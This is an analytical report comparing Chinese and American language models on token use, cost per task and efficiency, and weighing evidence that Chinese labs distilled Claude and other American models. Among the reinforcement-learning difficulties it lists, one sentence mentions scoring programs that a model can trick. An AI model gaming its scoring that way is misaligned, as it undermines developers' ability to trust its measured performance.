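The phrase "fewer tokens" comes from the headline of Osmonbekov's Fortune article, but the article contains no token counts. Burke called American labs "token hogs" but gave no figures, and his argument about attention concerns the compute used per token, not the number of tokens.

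### Tokens written

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and records how many tokens it uses, including for reasoning. In July, Kimi K3 used about 132 million tokens over nine evaluations, about a fifth fewer than the roughly 166 million used by its predecessor, K2.6, and scored 13 points higher. This is a gain in token efficiency, but only over an older Chinese model.

A comparison with American models has to account for effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives results at each setting on the September version of the index, which had ten evaluations. The table adds results for two newer American models from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

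| Model and effort setting | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | 78,000 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 27,000 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 47 | 29,000 | $1.99 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 44 | 48,000 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 44 | 20,000 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 39 | 8,000 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 34 | 4,000 | $0.26 |
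| Kimi K3 (low) | 30 | 12,000 | $1.15 |

K3 at maximum effort and Sol at its second-highest setting both scored 44, but K3 wrote 2.4 times as many tokens per task. Over the whole index, K3 wrote 161 million tokens and Sol wrote 51 million, a ratio of about 3.2. The per-task ratio is lower because the per-task average gives some tests more weight than others. K3 cost 70% more per task than Sol, even though its output price was $15 per million tokens and Sol's was $20.

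The American models also differ widely in how many tokens they use. Fable 5.1 generated almost three times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra for the same score. Burke's term "token hogs" could describe Fable 5.1 but not Astra.

Chinese models also differ from one another in how many tokens they use. In June, GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task, DeepSeek V4 Pro 37,000, Kimi K2.6 35,000 and MiniMax-M3 24,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5.1 and scored 11 points higher, but it wrote 65% more tokens. Z.AI may have gained some of that ability by letting the model reason for longer, which makes it more expensive to run.

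These counts are not exactly comparable. Artificial Analysis uses the token counts that each provider reports, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and providers' software divides the same text into tokens differently. A 10% difference between two companies' models could therefore come only from how tokens are counted, but a 2.4-fold difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

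### Time on long office tasks

Artificial Analysis found that Moonshot AI's K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens per task on AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office tasks, up from 42,000 for K2.6. Each task belongs to a simulated business project with thousands of files, and the model must produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. K3 took 83 turns, or separate steps, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

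K3 took 56.4 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. Each task cost $10.57 with K3, about ten times as much as with K2.6 and more than with Claude Opus 4.8. K3 used fewer tokens than K2.6 across the whole index but nearly three times as many on these tasks.

Part of the delay comes from slow servers. K3 wrote 120,000 tokens in 56.4 minutes, or about 35 tokens per second, while Sol wrote about 60 per second in the September comparison. At Sol's speed, K3 would have needed 33 minutes, still longer than Fable took.

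Kimi K3.1 Pro is also slow, averaging 38.6 minutes per task on the latest index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort takes 19.2 minutes and scores 57, compared with 46 for K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Moonshot also sells a High Speed version of K3.1 Pro, which gets the same score as the standard version in 16.3 minutes. Slowness is therefore weak evidence that a model is inefficient, because the provider can make the same model faster by serving it differently.

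### Tokens read

Users also pay for the text an agent reads. At each turn, the agent rereads its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier work. Providers cache this text and charge much less for it when the agent reads it again. Moonshot gives a 90% discount, so K3.1 Pro's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens.

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro gives an estimate of how much this rereading costs. Willison reported that the High Speed version costs twice as much per token, except for cached input, which costs the same. But the cost per task rises only from $3.68 to $4.42. If both versions use the same number of tokens, that increase of about $0.74 equals what the standard version costs for everything except cached input. Cached input costs the other $2.94, which is 80% of the total and corresponds to nearly 15 million tokens per task.

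For an agent, the cost of rereading can matter more than the number of tokens it writes. Compressed caches and sparse attention reduce this cost. Burke may be right that Chinese designs make long tasks cheaper, even though the headline is wrong about the number of tokens.

### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by multiplying each model's input, cached input, reasoning and answer tokens by the provider's prices and taking a weighted average over the index. The table shows the results for July 2026, from the K3 launch report and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

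| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | $0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceX | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 51 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |

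DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the cheapest, at about a seventieth of Fable 5's cost, but it also had the lowest score. The other Chinese models look cheap mainly when compared with Anthropic's. K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 for a similar score, but only 10% less than Sol, which scored higher. GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level until early July, when OpenAI released Luna and Meta released Muse Spark. Both matched its score for less, and Grok 4.5 scored higher at almost the same cost.

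In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 at a cost of $2.11 per task, according to Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 at $3.26 on a slightly earlier version of the index. K3.1 Pro therefore cost about a third less per task, even though its prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens are a fifth of Astra's. It must have used roughly three times as many tokens as Astra, counting both input and output.

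Artificial Analysis also identifies the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. In September, this group included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol made up most of it. Chinese labs have sometimes offered the cheapest model at a given level, but none of these leads has been secure for long.

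### CAISI's cost comparison

CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. GPT-5.4 mini was slightly weaker than V4 Pro overall.

CAISI then compared the two models' costs on questions both answered correctly. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. This is a demanding test for DeepSeek because it compares V4 with the cheapest comparable American model instead of an expensive flagship. But it excludes the cost of questions that either model got wrong. It also excludes PortBench, the held-out programming test, because CAISI's cost method could not handle its scoring.

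The prices in the test are consistent with the idea that DeepSeek's design lowers the cost of rereading text. V4's ordinary input cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini's ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but its cached input cost about a fifth as much ($0.0145 against $0.075). DeepSeek could afford the low cached price partly because V4 stores far less data per token than its predecessor, though the company may also have chosen to make little profit on cached text.

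CAISI had found the opposite seven months earlier. In September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention after releasing the model in the earlier test, so better engineering is a plausible reason for the change. But the two tests also used different American models and benchmarks, and prices had changed.

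DeepSeek has since cut V4 Pro's output price from $3.48 to about $0.87 per million tokens, the figure Gordon gave in July. If its other prices fell by the same proportion and OpenAI's prices stayed the same, V4 would now be 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on the same seven benchmarks.

### Larridin's "fifth of the cost"

Kanitkar claims that Chinese models can do about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. The figure is worth taking seriously because it comes from work inside companies, where Larridin sees how its customers use AI. Tests like Artificial Analysis's can miss what matters in that work, such as whether a model can handle a company's old and badly documented code.

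But neither Kanitkar nor the article gives the number of companies or tasks, or explains who decided that a result was good enough. They also don't give the share of tasks that American models do reasonably well by the same standard. If that share were 85%, the Chinese models would look much closer to the American ones than "75%" suggests. It's also unclear whether the cost figure refers to the price per token or the cost of a finished task, and whether it includes failed attempts and the time engineers spend checking the code.

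How much a Chinese model saves depends mostly on which American model it is compared with. In July GLM-5.2, one of the models Kanitkar named, cost 18% as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8, which is close to his figure of one fifth. It cost 31% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Luna. His figure is therefore believable for a company that had been using Anthropic's models for everything, but not for one that had already moved its simpler work to a cheap American model.

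Even if the figure is right, a company that moved only its easier tasks to a Chinese model would cut its whole bill by less than four fifths. If every task cost the same and the company moved the easiest three quarters, it would pay 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 40% of its old bill. If the hardest quarter had accounted for half of its spending, it would pay 60%. Gordon reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models, which is within this range. That figure comes from Coinbase's chief executive and doesn't show whether the quality of the work changed.

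### Why a low price is weak evidence of efficiency

Providers set prices for business reasons and can change them without changing the model. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1 Flash at busy times as at quiet ones, according to figures in Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). A given request takes the same amount of computation at either time. Moonshot likewise charges about a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3, although both have 2.8 trillion parameters.

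Two open-weight models that needed similar amounts of compute to write their output differed widely in cost. In June, GLM-5.2 used 40 billion parameters for each of the 43,000 tokens it wrote per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro used 49 billion for each of its 37,000. At two operations per parameter, each model needed about 3.5 quadrillion operations per task, but GLM-5.2 cost $0.46 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.05. This estimate omits attention and reading the input, where V4's design probably saves a good deal of compute. Z.AI also charged about five times as much per output token as DeepSeek, so much of the ninefold difference in cost probably comes from pricing.

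Chinese prices can be lower for reasons unrelated to a model's design or efficiency. Gordon reports that Chinese companies accept lower profits to win customers, and that electricity is cheaper in China than in much of the United States. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told him that the price of one Nvidia chip buys ten Chinese ones. Cunningham estimates that three to five Huawei chips do the work of one recent Nvidia chip when running a finished model. If Chen and Cunningham are describing similar chips, the hardware for a given amount of work costs 30% to 50% as much in China, before electricity.

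American prices may also be far above running costs. Kanitkar told Gordon that Anthropic's prices cover its research, while a company that runs a downloaded model pays only for chips and energy. Anthropic also doesn't have to compete with companies that sell its models without having paid to develop them.

Any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, so competing hosts' prices give a better clue to its running cost. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash in July, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The host has no research costs to recover and little reason to subsidise DeepSeek's model for long, so running V4 Flash probably costs less than $0.18 per million tokens, and DeepSeek doesn't appear to be selling it at a loss. However, a host could save money by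 running a less accurate version, which Artificial Analysis began measuring in August. Host prices can't provide the same check on Claude or GPT, because outsiders can't run those models on their own chips.

### Cheap running and the origin of a model's abilities

The compute needed to run a model depends on its design and on how many tokens it processes, not on who wrote its training examples. If DeepSeek replaced a thousand of V4's training examples from human experts with equally long answers from Claude, the model would still use 49 billion parameters to process each token. Training data can change how much a model writes, since a model trained on long solutions tends to write long ones. But a developer can get long or short solutions from people, its own models or a rival's models.

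Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index in August, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). It has only 27 billion parameters, so it needs little computation per token whatever Alibaba charges. That is much stronger evidence of running efficiency than a low price. But Alibaba may have trained it on the answers of a larger model, either its own or an American one, and Qwen would cost the same to run in either case.

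## How much was taken from American models, and how much could it teach?

Anthropic has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese labs, probably far more text than a lab needs for fine-tuning. Experiments suggest that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute needed to reach a given test score by several times. But the best models also depend on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers help less, and researchers disagree about how much those answers still matter.

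### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Nearly all the published counts come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges (a request to Claude and its reply). In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Reuters reported that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million to Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger counts. All the figures in the table are minimums.

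| Company | Earlier count of exchanges | September count of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million, reported in February | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million, reported in February | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000, reported in February | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | No figure | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
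| Xiaomi | No figure | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's requests overlap, so adding them would count some requests twice. Together they imply that Alibaba sent at least 122 million requests between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either Alibaba began sending requests faster after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later found traffic that its first count had missed.

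Anthropic says it linked the February accounts to the labs through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic also says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are specific, but only Anthropic holds the records. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, an American policy group that wants stronger protection for US models, describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

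In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also wrote that people at DeepSeek had built software to query American models and collect their answers automatically for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. These passages don't provide a second count of how much was allegedly taken.

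### What the labs did with the exchanges

Anthropic can see the requests and replies on its own systems but not another company's training runs, so it has to infer whether and how the labs trained on the answers.

The inference is strongest for Alibaba. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's requests forced Claude to write out its reasoning in a fixed format, and Alibaba turned the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba would have had little reason to collect millions of answers in that form unless it planned to train on them.

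Other exchanges had different purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The rest may only have served customers. Anthropic attributed three million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.AI. Most of them were used to clean up reasoning that Z.AI had already collected, so one training example may have taken several exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to help program its training software.

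Lambert writes in Interconnects that this kind of data processing is the most common use of other companies' models. A lab may use many tokens to filter and rewrite data and get only a few good tokens from it.

The counts may also be too low. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect more. A count of the labs' own requests would miss these transcripts.

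### How much text was it, and what did it cost?

To estimate the amount of training data, Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot's and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges from the February report would then contain 164 billion to 410 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped build, contained 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable, and that the Claude data could "meaningfully improve" a model after pre-training.

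The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. The joint advisory's figures suggest a length closer to 1,000 tokens. At that length, the same 16.4 million exchanges would hold less text than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The table shows both cases, with the cost of the longer exchanges at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens.

| Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Cost of the longer exchanges |
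|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 0.15 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $22,500 to $56,000 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 billion | 164 to 410 billion | $2.5 to $6.2 million |
| DeepSeek, July | 12 billion | 121 to 303 billion | $1.8 to $4.5 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 billion | 230 to 575 billion | $3.5 to $8.6 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | $23 to $57 million |

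Lambert's range is plausible for agent tasks, where a request can include whole files of code. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, says Anthropic has also claimed to have turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. But an agent resends much of the same text at every step, so longer exchanges probably contain a larger share of repeated input, which teaches the student nothing new. By September the assumed length matters less for Alibaba, whose exchanges would total more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's set even at 1,000 tokens each.

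These costs are small by industry standards. MiniMax's share of the February exchanges would have cost it $2 million to $5 million, compared with the $141 million it spent on compute for research and training in one year. The labs may have paid less, since repeated input is cheaper than output and the US agencies say the labs shared subscriptions.

The price of the answers is therefore a poor measure of their value to the labs, which saved the cost of creating equally good data themselves. Suppose a lab hired experts to write 800,000 worked solutions, the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. If each solution took an hour and cost $50, the bill would be $40 million. Buying the same number from a model at the assumed price would cost $60,000 if each solution were 5,000 tokens long. In practice, a lab would usually have its own model write most of the solutions,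 but it would still have to find out which problems, formats and methods produce a good student model.

Using an American model's answers also saves chip time. Lambert points out that a lab with more money than chips can effectively buy compute this way, because the answers are generated on another company's chips. The Olmo team used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data, and DeepSeek used 2.8 million for the whole training of V3, so the saving could be substantial for a lab short of chips. Lambert adds that getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

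### What students learned in experiments

In January 2025, DeepSeek ran one of the best-known experiments, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples from R1 (about 4 billion tokens). The table gives percentage scores that Epoch AI collected for two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one science test (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
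|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on every test. The smallest did well on MATH, but it solved few AIME problems, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Small models can evidently learn enough from a strong teacher to do well on an easier test without gaining most of the teacher's ability.

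The apparent saving in compute therefore depends on the test. Epoch AI found that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, but at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. Someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation could easily make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Epoch AI describes the Qwen students as learning from R1's full probabilities, as in Hinton's original method, but DeepSeek says it used ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text. Fine-tuning on text is closer to what a lab can do with Claude's answers, though an important difference is that R1 shows its full reasoning.

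Far smaller data sets can also have a large effect. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it reason for longer. The solutions probably taught the model to work through a problem at length using what it had learned in pre-training, since a thousand of them can't have taught it much mathematics.

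So even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could in principle have changed a model's behaviour. Lambert thinks they did not, and expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek V4. By the time of the February report, DeepSeek had been building its own reasoning models for more than a year, so it had less to gain from a small set of examples than the Qwen model did. The 12.1 million exchanges in July were a much larger set, but they came after V4's release in April and could only have helped later models.

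Anthropic has tested how much a model gains from training on Claude's hidden reasoning. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, according to 许. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Using the full reasoning therefore cut failures by nearly a third, from 28.2% to 19.6%, which explains why the labs allegedly tried so hard to get it. The comparison measures only what full reasoning adds over summaries, which is part of what a student model gains from its teacher.

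Anthropic also says it achieved "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, and that improvements in reasoning carried over to subjects the exchanges barely covered. Anthropic has an interest in showing that distillation is powerful, but the R1 experiment by DeepSeek, which is on the other side of the dispute, also suggests that it is.

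### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

To judge how far distillation could make up for scarce compute, Epoch AI looked for cases in which the student model kept most of its ability across many kinds of task. The evidence was limited, but two examples gave a rough idea of how large the effect was.

Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which cut training compute roughly sixfold. Epoch AI treats this figure as an upper bound on the savings from distillation because other parts of the training recipe also contributed. The figure leaves out the millions of chip-hours used to generate the synthetic data. A lab that gets its data from Claude does not need its own chips to generate it.

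The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters. Yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, the same rate at which Arena voters preferred the top American model to the top Chinese one in March 2026. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

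From these cases, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can improve compute efficiency several-fold, but not tenfold. It considers distillation the most convincing of the ways a lab with little compute might keep up. A lab that has a tenth of the leader's compute and trails by four to eight months still has to make up for a factor of about two to five, and distillation could cover much or all of that.

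But a leading Chinese model probably gains less than the models in these examples. OpenAI can train its mini models on the larger models' full probabilities and reasoning, which outsiders mostly can't access. The students in the experiments were also small or had little training in reasoning, so they had a lot to learn. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are large models that were already close to their alleged teachers on many tasks.

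Epoch AI warns that distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than in general use. If a lab trains a model on millions of Claude's solutions to coding problems, the model will improve most at problems of that kind. Some of the apparent saving in compute could then reflect tuning towards well-known tests, which probably also made V4 look better than it is in DeepSeek's own results.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell how much a campaign improves a model's abilities. It says the improvement probably depends on the skill being copied and on how well the lab incorporates the data into its own training.

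### Why distillation may be overrated

Two researchers who work on training models think the American accusations exaggerate the importance of distillation. Lambert argues this in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument on his blog. Both accept that answers from American models are useful at the start of training for reasoning, either in supervised fine-tuning or in "mid-training", a stage just before it. But they argue that most of the later progress comes from reinforcement learning.

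Reinforcement learning requires the model's own attempts. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, perhaps 16, and a program gives each attempt a score r. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to r − r̄, where r̄ is the group's average score, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked in its above-average attempts.

A solution from Claude fits this process poorly. It contains steps the student would rarely take and lacks the student's typical mistakes, so it gives the method little to correct. Engineers call such data off-policy because it comes from something other than the model being trained. According to Lambert, generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a lab can't hand that work to another company's model.

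DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model can learn to reason without any example solutions. It trained a model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, starting directly from the pre-trained V3. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and Millidge says the method was less efficient than starting from reasoning traces. But the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

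R1-Zero is strong evidence that the hidden reasoning of American models was not essential. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek got no help from American models, because R1-Zero was trained from V3. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek used distilled data for V3, and web pages used in pre-training can contain chatbot answers that people have posted. Millidge raises a similar doubt about a recent Microsoft model that supposedly learned to reason from scratch, because reasoning traces are now all over the internet.

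Lambert says that fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers contributes a smaller share of a model's ability than it did before labs scaled up reinforcement learning. To build a model comparable to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, a lab still has to generate and filter more data after the first fine-tuning set, then run reinforcement learning at length.

He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, both found it very hard to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often worked better. Some teachers even make a student worse. If he is right, a lab may gain little from using the latest Claude. MiniMax seems to have thought otherwise. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. But the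 new model's answers may not have helped as much as MiniMax hoped.

Millidge also objects to treating distillation as peculiar to China. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In his view, this is distilling from people, and Chinese labs distil from American models instead because it is far cheaper. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. This is a good argument that Chinese labs could replace American models' answers by paying experts. But in making it, Millidge concedes that they have avoided a large expense, which is part of what the US agencies allege.

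### What a good start is worth

A model learns little from reinforcement learning if it almost never succeeds. When all 16 attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises its success rate to one in 20, that share rises to 56%, and the lab gets about 35 times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts.

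Millidge replies that a lab can do without a teacher model by making many attempts at a problem and fine-tuning on the successful ones. He admits that this wastes some compute. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and each took 10,000 tokens, the lab would have to generate ten million tokens on its own chips for each good example. It could instead buy a 10,000-token answer from another company's model for 15 cents, at $15 per million tokens, which would be a considerable saving for a lab that is short of chips.

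But he also says that getting the first successes is rarely the main difficulty. Labs struggle more with building varied practice tasks and with scoring programs that make mistakes or that a model can trick. A lab has to solve these problems through its own engineering.

Anthropic alleges that the Chinese labs used Claude for these jobs. It says Z.AI had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and judge the outputs of other models. It says Xiaomi had Claude rebuild programming environments from old conversations, and Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. American models may therefore have contributed to this stage without supplying any of the attempts. Claude would then have been doing skilled work for the labs more than teaching their models, and an estimate based on copied answers would miss much of the benefit.

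Lambert doubts this made a large difference. He says using a model to grade attempts is messy, the strongest models are too expensive for it, and there were very few samples. The last point fits DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges better than the millions in Anthropic's September report. But Anthropic does not break those millions down by purpose, so nobody can say how many were used to grade attempts or build tasks.

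DeepSeek's own experiments show that a smaller model can learn more from a teacher's answers than from reinforcement learning. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained only on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA. The version trained without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA.

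R1-Zero, which is much larger than the Qwen model, reached 71.0% on AIME without a teacher. Large models seem to find good solutions on their own more easily than small ones, so Lambert and Millidge's argument is stronger for flagship models like K3. But these results are for mathematics and science questions with known answers, which are the easiest kind to score.

Answers from American models probably help more in areas where a lab's own model is still weak. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect suitable problems, buy solutions from an American model, and use them to start training its own model on such problems. He adds that finding good problems is now often harder than getting the answers.

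Agent skills are another such area, and Anthropic says the labs concentrated on them. A long task gives a weak model many chances to fail. K3 averaged 83 steps per task on Artificial Analysis's office tasks. If any mistake ruins a task of that length, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 1.4% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 43%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a modest improvement in each step can still take a model from almost never completing a task to being able to practise it. In February, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, which made it an unusually valuable teacher. He expected that advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

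A distilled model can also outperform the model it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. He thinks Chinese labs are unlikely to pass American ones this way, but the example contradicts Bessent's claim that labs which distil American models "can never get ahead".

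### DeepSeek V4's distillation from its own models

DeepSeek also uses the word "distillation" in its account of how it trained V4, but for a different practice. It first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then combined their skills in one general model through on-policy distillation.

In this method, the student writes its own attempt, and a specialist teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each step. Training lowers the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two agree on every token. Suppose the student writes that the derivative of x² is x. A mathematics specialist would give "x" a low probability at that point and "2x" a high one, so the student learns where it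 went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning might indicate only that the final answer was incorrect.

On-policy distillation avoids the main weakness of training on Claude's solutions, because the student learns from its own attempts. But it requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written. DeepSeek can get these from its own specialist models, but not from Claude.

DeepSeek therefore didn't admit to copying American models when it described this method. But answers from American models could still have been used to fine-tune the specialists, and reached V4 through them. Lambert notes that as more labs distill from several teachers, it becomes harder to trace how much the first fine-tuning data contributed to the final model.

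## Do the dates and the models' behaviour show copying?

Release dates contradict parts of the joint advisory as written, and they make it unlikely that Claude Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3. Older American models came out early enough that they could have contributed much more. K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, which suggests that Moonshot trained it on some of Claude's text, but nobody has shown how much that text improved the model.

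### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025. Only two of the 12 models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly available by then. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold under those names. They may be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. The other eight came out after the original R1.

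DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the claim could still be true of later versions. For each American model, the table lists the first DeepSeek release that came at least four weeks later. Four weeks is short, but a lab could collect answers, train on them and test the result in that time.

| American model | Release | First DeepSeek release at least four weeks later | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
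| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 17 April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025 | 7 |
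| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 9 |

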